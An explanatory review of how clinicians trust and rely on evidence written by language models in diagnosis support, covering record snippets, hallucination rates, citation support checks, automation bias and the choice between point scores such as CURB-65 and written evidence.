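# Clinicians' trust in, and over-reliance on, evidence written by language models in diagnosis support

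## What language-model evidence is and how doctors use it

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that help doctors and other clinicians diagnose patients and decide on their care. Many of the newer ones run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Earlier systems mostly returned a number or an alert. A language model can also write reasons for or against a diagnosis in ordinary medical prose, and the clinician must judge how much weight to give them. Researchers study how accurate these reasons are and what clinicians do when those reasons are wrong.

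### One patient, one question

*Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. A clinician read the patient's chart quickly and judged pulmonary edema (fluid building up in the lungs) unlikely. The system then displayed a passage about an earlier heart tracing, which showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with a rapid rate. The passage ended, "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." The clinician raised the estimate to "somewhat likely", and a later report in the record mentioned pulmonary edema.

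The passage is an evidence snippet, a short text that a system offers as a reason for or against a diagnosis. A snippet is extractive if the system copies it word for word from the source, and abstractive if the model rewrites the source in its own words. The closing sentence about risk looks more like the model's inference than part of a report on a heart tracing. Rewriting makes snippets short and readable, but it can also introduce hallucinations, which are statements that the source does not support. In another record from the same test, the model wrote that the patient had a bleeding lesion in the colon, although according to the report the patient no longer had one.

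For the same patient, the doctor could also turn to the medical literature through OpenEvidence, a web-based product for clinicians that answers plain-language questions in writing, with references. Its chief executive prefers to call it a search engine, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review for librarians by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026). The product uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from what the search finds and what the model learned in training. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) lists the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *JAMA* journals among the company's licensed sources. A doctor who asks whether rapid atrial fibrillation can cause pulmonary edema would get a few paragraphs with citations.

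Or the doctor could paste a two-line history into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask what is going on. The reply would probably contain a generated rationale, an argument for a diagnosis in the model's own words. The argument might be that the racing heart has too little time to fill, so pressure backs up into the vessels of the lungs and fluid leaks out of them.

These texts differ a good deal in what the doctor can check. A doctor can check a record snippet against a dated note in the patient's chart. A cited answer can be checked against a publication, but the publication may support the sentence and still not fit this patient. A bare rationale has no source to look up, so the doctor can test it only against medical knowledge. Its physiology can be entirely correct and the diagnosis still wrong, for example when the patient actually has pneumonia.

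Commercial products combine these forms. OpenEvidence accepts both case details and general questions, and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York announced in March 2026 that they would make it available in their electronic health record, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

### Why doctors want such tools

Hospital records are long, and much of the text is repeated because clinicians copy old notes forward. This is usually called note bloat. In the test by McInerney and colleagues, the records averaged about 25 reports. The researchers had asked the clinicians to work fast, and they spent just under three minutes on each record. The system then found a fair number of passages that the clinicians rated useful but did not remember seeing.

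Missed information matters because diagnostic error is common and does serious harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 795,000 people in the United States die or are permanently disabled by it each year. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports from the same work that fifteen conditions account for more than half of these harms. Cancer, infection and vascular disease together account for about three quarters of them.

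National figures like that are calculated rather than counted. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a retrospective study of hospital patients, found a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 cases (15%). Patients were harmed in 43 of those 52 cases, and the harm was mostly moderate. Infections and cardiovascular disease were again the conditions most often missed or diagnosed late.

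Record snippets address facts buried in the chart, but not all diagnostic failures come from buried facts. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as biases in thinking do, so cited answers that supply the missing knowledge ought to help. However, he reports finding no study that directly tested whether this kind of support helps most where knowledge is the problem.

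### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Research on decision support distinguishes trust, which is what clinicians say or feel about a system, from reliance, which is whether they act on its advice. A doctor can call a chatbot unreliable in a survey and still order a test it suggested.

Clinicians' opinions of an answer are also a weak guide to its quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed model answers to difficult medical questions, and their satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, has cited doctors' approval in response to doubts about accuracy, saying that there is no contest over which tool they use and trust. *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a column in the newspaper Avvenire, objects that he treats use and trust as the same thing, so that the product's spread counts as proof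 of its merit.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means ignoring correct advice. Suppose the system suggests pulmonary edema. A doctor who treats for edema because of that suggestion is over-relying if the patient has pneumonia, while a doctor who dismisses the snippet is under-relying if the patient does have edema. A doctor could eliminate over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or under-reliance by accepting all of it, but reducing both at once is difficult.

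The case that opened this section ended well, but it was one of only seven in which the evidence changed a clinician's mind. By contrast, McInerney and colleagues count five cases in which the estimated likelihood changed, usually increasing, for a condition other than the one recorded in later notes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without checking it against other information. It produces two kinds of error:

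- An error of commission is acting on wrong advice. The doctor reads that the patient is at risk of edema and gives a diuretic, a drug that drains fluid, without looking at the chest X-ray that would have shown pneumonia.
- An error of omission is missing what the system did not flag. The snippets all concern the heart and lungs, an old scan in the same record shows a suspicious nodule, and the doctor does not go looking because nothing on the screen gave a reason to.

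Omissions are harder to notice because they leave no mistaken sentence to point to afterwards. Automation bias and over-reliance also differ slightly. A doctor may carefully check a wrong suggestion, find it plausible and follow it, which is over-reliance without a failure to check.

Sánchez proposes the term calibrated reliance for a better habit, in which clinicians first work out for themselves what the diagnosis might be, then weigh the system's answer alongside the other findings and look into any disagreement. At the other extreme, clinicians anchor on the system's answer and defer to it when they disagree. He presents these as two ends of a continuum, not as observed types of doctor. General practice trainees in Germany described something close to calibrated reliance in the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. They typically said that they worked out their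 own diagnosis first and then used the model as a cross-check. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Because these are self-reports, they are evidence about trust and do not establish how the trainees act when the model is wrong.

### The point score, and what log-odds are

Doctors used additive risk scores to weigh evidence long before language models. These scores give fixed points for a few findings and convert the total into a risk. CURB-65, a score for patients with pneumonia, is named after its five items: confusion, urea, respiratory rate, blood pressure, and age 65 or over. Here is the score for a patient aged 72.

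| Item | Scores 1 point if | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | newly present | none | 0 |
| Urea | above 7 mmol/L | 9 mmol/L | 1 |
| Respiratory rate | 30 or more breaths a minute | 32 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | systolic below 90 or diastolic 60 or below (mmHg) | normal | 0 |
| Age | 65 or over | 72 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 |

Lim and colleagues, who introduced the score in the journal *Thorax* in 2003, reported that about 17% of patients with 3 points died within 30 days. A doctor can redo the sum at the bedside. But the score is coarse, since a respiratory rate of 45 adds the same single point as a rate of 30. It is also narrower in scope than the snippets. It estimates the risk of death assuming the patient has pneumonia, and does not help a doctor tell pneumonia from pulmonary edema.

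Probability is a poor scale for adding up evidence because the total can exceed 100%. For example, if a patient's risk is 30% and each of two findings adds 40 percentage points, the total is 110%. Statisticians therefore use odds, p/(1−p), which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. They then take the logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition, to get the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)).

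Suppose a diagnosis starts with a probability of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, and the log-odds (using the natural logarithm) are about −2.2. A finding that triples the odds adds about 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) to the log-odds, which makes the odds 1 to 3 and the probability 25%. A second finding of equal weight brings the log-odds to 0, a probability of 50%, and a third raises the probability to 75%. Each finding adds the same amount to the log-odds, although the probability rises by 15 percentage points the first time and by 25 each of the next two times. A finding against the diagnosis subtracts from the log-odds in the same way, and the probability always stays between 0 and 100%.

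A single system can combine numbers with written evidence. The model by McInerney and colleagues starts from how common each diagnosis is and gives every snippet of evidence a positive or negative contribution in log-odds, so a clinician can read the snippet and see whether it raised or lowered the estimate. CURB-65 takes a simpler version of the same approach, giving equal weight to five fixed findings.

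### How many doctors use these tools

The broadest recent survey is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), for which 1,692 US physicians answered questions in January and February. Its headline figure of 81% needs care. It combines the 72% who use at least one AI application in their practice with another 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offers. For written evidence the detailed figures matter more:

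- 39% use summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024;
- 28% use generated summaries of patients' charts, up from 12%;
- 17% use "assistive diagnosis", up from 12%.

The last category may include image-reading software as well as language models. Either way, looking things up is much more common than asking for a diagnosis.

Use of generative AI has grown even faster among British general practitioners. In the 2025 round of an annual survey, 25% of 1,005 respondents used it in their clinical work (*General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*). By January 2026, the share was 52% of 1,004 (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*). Of those users, 28%, or about 14% of all respondents, used it for differential diagnosis,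 the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The respondents were a convenience sample from an online doctors' network, so the exact percentages are less certain than the increase.

The products doctors use depend heavily on the country. Two thirds of the British users named ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and nearly half named Heidi Health, which drafts notes from consultations. In the late summer of 2025, Bagla and colleagues surveyed hospitalists, the clinicians who look after patients on the wards, at a hospital in Atlanta. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI; 28 named OpenEvidence and only 4 named ChatGPT. Each could name just one platform, so these figures probably understate chatbot use. Nearly all the users (31 of 36) had generated differential diagnoses with AI, though most did so in fewer than a quarter of cases. Availability explains part of the difference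 between the countries. OpenEvidence markets its product to US clinicians, and Avvenire reports that the company left the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, citing the EU's AI Act.

Records of actual use are rarer than surveys. A study in *JAMA* in October 2026 examined 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians put to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' questions, and treatment and management for 33.1%. Physicians also asked many questions outside their own fields, where they have the least knowledge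 to catch a wrong answer. About 70% of surgeons' questions, for example, concerned non-surgical topics.

Vendors report similar figures, with less evidence to support them. OpenEvidence claims on its website that 65% of US physicians use it, but Exame cautions that nobody has measured this independently. Doximity, a physicians' network with its own question-answering tool, put AI use among the members it surveyed at 63% in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey*; 35% used it for literature searches. None of these figures measures quality. Exame also describes a June 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* in which three general-purpose models outperformed both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another literature-based product, on all three sets of test questions. A letter in the same journal in September disputed how far those tests justify the conclusion.

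## Producing evidence snippets and checking them

The snippet about atrial fibrillation came from a system in which a language model searches the notes for evidence, a smaller network scores each snippet, a formula combines the scores into a risk, and a ranking determines which snippets the clinician sees first. McInerney and colleagues built it for cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema. Their paper gives the prompts and formulas in full, so readers can see where errors enter.

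### From the notes to a risk estimate

For each report in the record, the software asks the language model a yes/no question, such as "Is the patient at risk of pulmonary edema?" If the answer is yes, the software asks why and uses the reply as the snippet. If the answer is no, it produces no snippet from that report for that question. It uses other pairs of prompts to ask whether the patient already has the condition, or has a risk factor from a clinician's list, such as trouble swallowing for pneumonia. Each report can produce only one snippet per question, so if a report contains two separate reasons for concern, one may be lost.

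Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues found in *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (2023) that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt works badly. They asked two models about conditions that the patients in 40 notes did not have. With the combined prompt, FLAN-T5-XXL answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes and Mistral-Instruct for 27.9%. When the yes/no question came first and alone, both models answered "no" all 40 times. The test used only absent conditions, so it does not measure how much real evidence the two-step method misses.

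Next, ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical notes, turns each snippet *eⱼ* into a vector (a list of numbers), *f*(*eⱼ*). During training, the system learns a vector *wᵢ* for each diagnosis. The dot product of the two vectors is the snippet's contribution to the log-odds of that diagnosis:

*cᵢⱼ* = *wᵢ* · *f*(*eⱼ*)

A neural additive model then combines the contributions. Models of this type score each input separately with a neural network and combine the scores without interactions. Here the formula is

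risk of diagnosis *i* = σ( *bᵢ* + (1/*E*) Σⱼ *cᵢⱼ* )

where *E* is the number of snippets, *bᵢ* is the log-odds of the diagnosis among the training patients, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns log-odds back into a probability. Without interactions, the model cannot represent that a fast heart rate means one thing in a patient with a fever and another in a patient with a failing heart. In exchange, every snippet has one contribution per diagnosis, and the clinician can see it.

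Suppose that 10% of patients have pulmonary edema, so *b* is −2.20, and that the system finds three snippets with contributions of +1.5, +0.6 and −0.3. Their average is 0.6, which raises the log-odds to −1.60 and the risk to about 17%. Most neural additive models add the contributions instead, which here would give a sum of 1.8 and a risk of about 40%. McInerney and colleagues preferred the average because the number of snippets varies between patients and averaging worked better in their tests.

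With averaging, a fourth snippet with a contribution of 0 lowers the average to 0.45 and the risk to about 15%, even though it is not evidence against edema. Findings that agree also don't reinforce one another. Three snippets of +1.5 each give a risk of 33%, the same as one such snippet alone, whereas summing them would give 91%. But summing is more vulnerable to copied notes. If the +1.5 snippet appears twice in the original example, the summed risk rises from 40% to 75%, while the averaged risk rises from 17% to 20%.

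The display also shows the risk that each snippet would imply by itself. For the +1.5 snippet this is 33%, while the overall estimate is 17%. A clinician who does not know about the averaging could easily take the difference for a mistake. The researchers thought the individual effects looked inflated, and they told the clinicians in their test to judge mainly the direction of each effect.

Because *b* is a separate term, another hospital can put in its own figure. With a prevalence of 2%, the same three snippets give a risk of 3.6%. This works only if each finding carries the same weight in both hospitals' patients.

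A long record yields more snippets than anyone has time to read, so the system ranks them by their average squared contribution across the *Q* diagnoses:

score of snippet *j* = (1/*Q*) Σᵢ *cᵢⱼ*²

Squaring treats evidence for and against a diagnosis alike. It also favors snippets that matter a lot for one diagnosis over those that matter a little for several. With three diagnoses, a snippet contributing +1.5, 0 and 0 scores 0.75, while one contributing +0.8 to each scores 0.64, even though its contributions add up to more.

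To train the model, the researchers needed to know which patients went on to receive each diagnosis. Billing codes contain errors and appear only at the end of a stay, so they used FLAN-T5-XXL to extract the diagnoses from later notes. For each condition, clinicians judged about 80% or more of these labels correct. With an early version of the prompt, FLAN-T5-XXL sometimes labeled patients as having pneumonia when the note had ruled it out. The researchers noticed this and changed the wording, but the same language model still produced both the evidence and the labels, so a misreading could affect both.

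On these labels, the model had an AUROC of 73.3, meaning that it gave a patient who gets the diagnosis a higher score than one who does not 73.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50. An additive model that used every sentence of the record reached 79.5, about the same as a black-box network (79.6). The additive structure therefore barely lowered the AUROC, while reducing the record to snippets lowered it by about six points. The snippet version also had a recall of only 15%. It flagged about one in seven of the diagnoses it should have, so it is better suited to finding passages in the record than to alerting clinicians to a diagnosis.

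### A test with four clinicians

Four clinicians from the paper's own team reviewed the records of 24 patients. The researchers also tested two ablations, which are reduced versions of the method. One ranked the model's snippets by the model's confidence in its own wording instead of by log-odds. The other used the log-odds ranking on raw sentences from the record. The table shows the share of snippets that each clinician rated useful or very useful.

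| Annotator | Model's snippets, confidence ranking | Raw sentences, log-odds ranking | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% of 20 | 7.1% of 14 | 30.8% of 13 |
| 2 | 50.0% of 6 | 40.0% of 5 | 35.7% of 14 |
| 3 | 23.1% of 13 | 35.3% of 17 | 42.9% of 14 |
| 4 | 18.8% of 16 | 20.0% of 20 | 41.7% of 12 |
| Average | 24.2% | 25.6% | 37.8% |

The full method did best on average, but annotator 2 rated it worst. A rough 95% confidence interval for its lead over confidence ranking runs from −4 to +31 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference.

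Clinicians changed their minds seven times in 58 reviews, and only two of those changes were towards a condition that later notes recorded. Both followed snippets from the version with confidence ranking, not from the full method. The full method changed two estimates. In one, a snippet about chronic lymphocytic leukemia led a clinician to change the estimate for cancer from "unlikely" to "very likely", although the software had found no cancer diagnosis in the later notes. Leukemia is a cancer, so a mismatch with the labels does not prove that the snippet misled the clinician.

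The study was too small to show that snippets improve diagnosis. It also had no comparison group of clinicians who looked at the record a second time without snippets, and some of them might have changed their minds too.

### Hallucinations in text from the record

The language model produced 108 snippets for this test, 42 of them abstractive. A clinician compared those 42 with the original reports and found five hallucinations, two of which were partial.

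| Model's sentence | What the report contained | Earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient has a bleeding colon lesion." | The patient no longer had the lesion | Useful |
| "The patient has a history of heart failure." | Only a coronary bypass operation, in a report that seemed cut off | Useful |
| "The patient had a brain tumor removed." | A pituitary adenoma, which clinicians do not usually call a brain tumor | Useful |
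| "The patient has a history of sepsis." | "R/O", meaning that sepsis was still to be ruled out | Weakly correlated |
| "The patient has a mass in her breast." | A mass in the report's header but not in its body | Weakly correlated |

Five hallucinations in 42 snippets is a rate of 12%, but with so few snippets the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%. More worrying, the clinicians had rated three of the five hallucinations as useful, and all three came from the full method. In four of the five cases, the clinician remembered seeing the information in the record. McInerney and colleagues suggest that some of these statements had been true of the patient at another time. If so, a quick reading of the chart offers little protection, because the false sentence sounds familiar.

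Other hallucinations have no basis in the record. In the study by Ahsan and colleagues, three radiologists checked evidence that the models had found for 16 combinations of patient and diagnosis. They judged 9.4% of FLAN-T5-XXL's evidence and 4.9% of Mistral-Instruct's to be hallucinated. For a patient with suspected demyelination (loss of the insulation around nerve fibers), FLAN-T5-XXL reported numbness and tingling in the arms and legs. The record mentioned neither symptom, but both are typical of demyelination, and hallucinations that fit the suspected diagnosis are hard to spot.

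Both models tended to assign a lower probability to their hallucinated wording than to accurate wording, and this difference separated the two quite well (AUROC above 90). A system could therefore hold back snippets with low confidence, but it would miss some hallucinations. The version that ranked snippets by this kind of confidence still showed a clinician the false history of sepsis.

More recent figures for longer texts are higher, but less certain. *CuraView* (2026) reports a test in which Meditron-7B, an open medical model, wrote discharge summaries for 25 patients. An automatic detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and classed 38 of those 45 as invented facts. No physician checked the flags, so 29% is a screening estimate. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites rates of 15–35% for clinical notes, but argues that strict criteria wrongly count legitimate medical inference as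 hallucination. The closing sentence of the atrial fibrillation snippet is probably an inference of this kind, and the clinician who checked for hallucinations did not list it as an error. Before measuring a hallucination rate, a hospital has to decide whether such inferences count. A practical solution is to display them separately from the facts in the record.

### What newer record systems do

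FLAN-T5-XXL, a 2022 model with 11.3 billion parameters, is now mainly of historical interest. Ahsan and colleagues chose models of that size because privacy rules required them to keep patient records on the hospital's own computers. Splitting each record into reports and asking one question about each report also suited models that could take in only a limited amount of text at a time.

Newer systems tend to write a connected answer or summary and then link it to the notes. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three ways of citing individual sentences from a patient's notes. The model can cite sentences as it writes, add citations after writing the answer, or write only from a fixed set of sentences it is given. Adding citations afterwards is risky because the model is then looking for support for something it has already written. Fixing the sentences beforehand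 avoids this, but the answer can be no better than the selection.

Other systems add a correction stage. In *AgenticSum* (2026), a model drafts a summary, a second prompt marks any words that the source note does not support, and the system rewrites them. Human raters compared the drafts with the revised versions, but every draft they saw contained some hallucinated content, so the comparison could not show how often the rewriting damages a correct summary.

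### How a cited answer comes about

To answer general medical questions, a system needs sources beyond the patient's record. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common form of retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts guidelines or articles into short chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then turns the clinician's question into a vector, fetches the chunks with the closest vectors and adds them to the language model's prompt. The model writes the answer and attaches the citations.

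Each stage can introduce errors. Splitting a guideline into passages may separate a recommendation from its exceptions. The search may return a passage about the right disease but the wrong group of patients. The model may also add a detail it learned in training, and a citation at the end of the sentence will then appear to support that detail too.

Some newer systems improve the search by involving the language model in it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had a model choose sections of guidelines from short summaries. It found the right section more often than a vector or keyword search did, and it returned fewer sections. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology system called CORA, which assesses whether the passages it has found are sufficient and searches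 again if they are not. It found sufficient passages within three rounds for only 45.5% of 4,855 questions. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of the underlying models only on that 45.5%, so the results may not hold for the other questions.

### How citations fail

According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the statement, or is unsuitable for the patient or the decision. The paper adds that an ordinary reference list helps, at best, with the first problem.

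Models invent sources mostly when they cite from memory. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the SourceCheckup study, found that only 41–69% of the web addresses from four models without search led to a real page, compared with 99% for GPT-4 with web search. According to an internet archive, few of the dead addresses had ever existed, so most were invented. More recent tests still find high rates of invented sources in some settings. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 models across 40 research fields in which 14% to 95% of references were hallucinated.

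Search has largely solved that problem, but it does not ensure that the source supports the statement. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of SourceCheckup, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Software split each answer into single statements, and a language model compared each statement with every source the answer cited. A statement passed if at least one source supported it. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one.

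These models are now old, but later studies still find that some real sources do not support the claims they are cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested AI agents on open biomedical research questions, almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. That figure may be too high, because the language model judging support saw only titles and abstracts, and non-experts who checked a sample flagged fewer errors. Physicians who judged CORA's sources considered 60.6% of them supportive. Perceived support also affected whether the physicians followed the system's answer.

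More searching may reduce the share of a model's claims that its cited pages support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on general research questions, not medical ones. The stronger models nearly always cited working pages on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of their claims. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. This part of the study covered only two models, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it is a reason to test search depth in a medical product.

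Partial support is harder to notice than a complete mismatch. Suppose an answer recommends a moderate-dose statin for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75. The quotation beneath it recommends the statin for people with diabetes but gives no ages. The quotation is genuine and relevant, but the reader cannot confirm the age range from it.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. They told 14 models to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim, then checked whether the quotation was in the source and whether it supported the whole claim. The table gives results for four of the models, as percentages of all their claims.

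| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports at least part of the claim | Quotation supports all of the claim | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The three larger models had already received guideline sections containing most of the missing support, but they quoted too little of the text. A developer can therefore fix much of the problem by searching the same sections again. The smallest model often failed to produce an exact quotation. The test was relatively easy because the researchers had generated every question from a passage in the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained an answer.

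A source can fully support a statement and still be outdated. The collection used by Zhang and colleagues includes a 2019 guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. If the newer guideline changes a recommendation, an exact quotation from the older one still passes every check in their study. An exact quotation from a current source that concerns different patients also passes. The support rates above do not count either error.

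A model's conclusions can be correct even when many of its statements are unsupported. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, asked three models to assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias. In simplified two-way comparisons, 90–98% of the judgments matched those of human reviewers, but an automatic check found support in the trial report for only 60–65% of the models' answers and explanations. The check may explain part of this gap, because it used only the five passages that a keyword search ranked highest. Also, when a model correctly noted that a trial had not reported something, there may have been no passage to quote.

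The percentages in these studies therefore cannot be compared directly. They depend on whether the judge saw an abstract, a whole page or a single quotation, and on whether partial support counted. A buyer whose vendor quotes a citation accuracy figure should ask about both.

### A procedure for checking

A developer or hospital can combine these methods into a series of checks, starting with the cheapest. Each of them misses certain errors.

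1. Quote where possible, and rewrite only where the original is unreadable. Software can then confirm that the quoted words are in the source. This step is necessary even with recent models, since only 69.0% of claude-haiku-4.5's citations passed that test in the study by Zhang and colleagues. An exact quotation can still mislead. In the test by McInerney and colleagues, the raw note "Basal cell skin ca." moved a clinician from "unlikely" to "very likely" for cancer. The quotation was accurate, but basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads and may have had nothing to do with why the patient was in intensive care. Quotations can also leave out a "no evidence of" just before the first quoted word, so the system should display the surrounding sentences.

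2. Link each statement to the exact passage, with its date, and not just to the document. For a patient's record this means the note and the sentence, and for a guideline the section and the year of publication. The system should store a copy of web pages, because they change or disappear. A link helps only if someone opens it, and it does nothing for a statement whose passage is on the right topic but does not support it.

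3. Run an automatic support check. A language model receives one statement at a time with the linked passage, and decides whether the passage supports it fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it. The method of Liang and colleagues also requires the checking model to quote the words behind its verdict, which makes a wrong verdict easier to find. For snippets from the record, Ahsan and colleagues split the task further. Their checking model lists the risk factors in a snippet, looks for each one in the note, and then decides whether it really is a risk factor for the diagnosis.

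In the 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, the automatic checker agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of statements, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85%. This suggests the checker can stand in for a doctor on routine cases, though it will still get a fair number wrong. It also cannot detect that a newer guideline exists or that another note contradicts the one it received. Checkers can also give too much credit to several reports of the same trial, as if each were a new study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this problem, and one remedy it tests is an instruction to group the reports by trial before weighing them.

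4. Have clinicians audit a sample. The sample should include statements that passed the automatic check as well as those that failed. When doctors reviewed 110 statements that the checker of Wu and colleagues had marked as unsupported, they agreed about 105 of them. This shows that the checker raised few false alarms for that model, but not how many unsupported statements it had let through. The audit should also take extra snippets from the top of the ranking, because clinicians see those most often and because the hallucinations that looked useful came from there.

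Audits are slow and easily miss rare errors. The radiologists in the study by Ahsan and colleagues needed at least nine hours for 16 cases. Even if an audit of 100 snippets finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Checking individual snippets also never reveals what the system left out. To find omissions, a clinician has to read some complete records without seeing the snippets, list the important findings, and compare that list with what the system displayed.

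## Choosing between a point score and written evidence

Designers of clinical software often say that clinicians prefer transparent additive scores, such as CURB-65, to models whose workings they cannot see. A hospital that believes this might reasonably choose a score over written evidence. The claim has some support, but very little of it concerns that choice. The support mixes three things: scores are widely used, clinicians say they like them, and a few experiments have tested how people respond when they can see one.

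### Where the claim comes from

In *Prognostic Models: Clinically Useful or Quickly Forgotten?*, a 1995 commentary in the *BMJ*, Wyatt and Altman argued that doctors need to see how a model is put together and to find its predictions plausible. They also wanted evidence that a model was accurate, worked in other hospitals and improved care. They based this on expert opinion rather than a survey of doctors.

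Goldstein and colleagues (2016) reviewed how researchers chose variables and tested their models in 107 studies that built risk models from electronic health records. They did not ask clinicians which kind of model they preferred, so the review cannot establish a preference.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin points out that an explanation added afterwards to a black box cannot match the model perfectly, because one that did would be the model itself. She also argues that for tables of meaningful measurements, a simple model is often about as accurate as a black box. Her argument is about what people should use, regardless of preference. It also applies to written evidence, because a generated rationale is separate from the process that produced the diagnosis and may not describe it,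 whereas the calculation behind a point score is its explanation.

The loss of accuracy seems modest where researchers have measured it. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) used data on 30,389 patients with heart failure to predict death within a year. Their neural network had an AUROC of 72.5, against 69.3 for the MAGGIC score, which clinicians already use. The comparison probably favors the score slightly, because its developers built it on data from the same group of studies.

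### Wide use, and how far it goes

Point scores are widely used in medicine, partly for reasons other than preference. Guidelines recommend them, and many were developed when the alternative was a sheet of regression coefficients. A doctor may fill in a score because the admission form has a box for it.

Doctors also leave many scores unused. *Three-stage intelligent support of clinical decision making* (Kovalchuk, Kopanitsa and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 review of 65 tools for estimating diabetes risk without a blood test. Only ten had any published report of use in screening. The barriers included practitioners' attitudes to the tools, the trouble of using them, and a lack of reimbursement.

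Even a well-known rule may have little influence on clinicians' decisions. In *Clinical Decision Rules "in the Real World"*, Brehaut and colleagues (2005) surveyed Canadian emergency physicians about the Ottawa ankle rules, a short checklist for deciding whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. About nine in ten said they used the rules always or most of the time, but fewer than half said they based the decision mainly on them, and under a third could recall the components correctly.

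A doctor who overrides a score is not necessarily making a mistake, because they may have seen something that the score leaves out. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) reviewed studies that compared diagnostic prediction rules with doctors' judgment, and found that the rules were rarely better. For buyers, this means that transparency alone does not get doctors to use a tool.

### A survey about two kinds of score

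*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on stated preference. It introduces AgentScore, in which a language model proposes yes/no rules and ordinary software tests them on patient data. This produces a checklist of at most six items, worth one point each. The language model is used only during development, and the finished checklist needs no computer.

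The researchers asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four of these checklists with scores from FasterRisk, an older method that can give items different weights. The clinicians did not know which method had produced which score, and were told to assume that both predicted equally well.

| Question | AgentScore | FasterRisk | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better matches guideline-style reasoning (72 judgments) | 85% | 15% | not offered |
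| Easier to apply at the bedside (72 judgments) | 71% | 29% | not offered |
| Would rather deploy (72 judgments) | 81% | 19% | not offered |
| Preferred overall (18 clinicians) | 67% | 6% | 28% |

The survey is evidence that clinicians prefer scores with one point per item to scores with unequal weights. The clinicians surveyed commented that weights such as +3 and +5 would force them to do sums under time pressure. Both options were additive scores, so the survey did not test whether clinicians prefer scores to black boxes or to written evidence.

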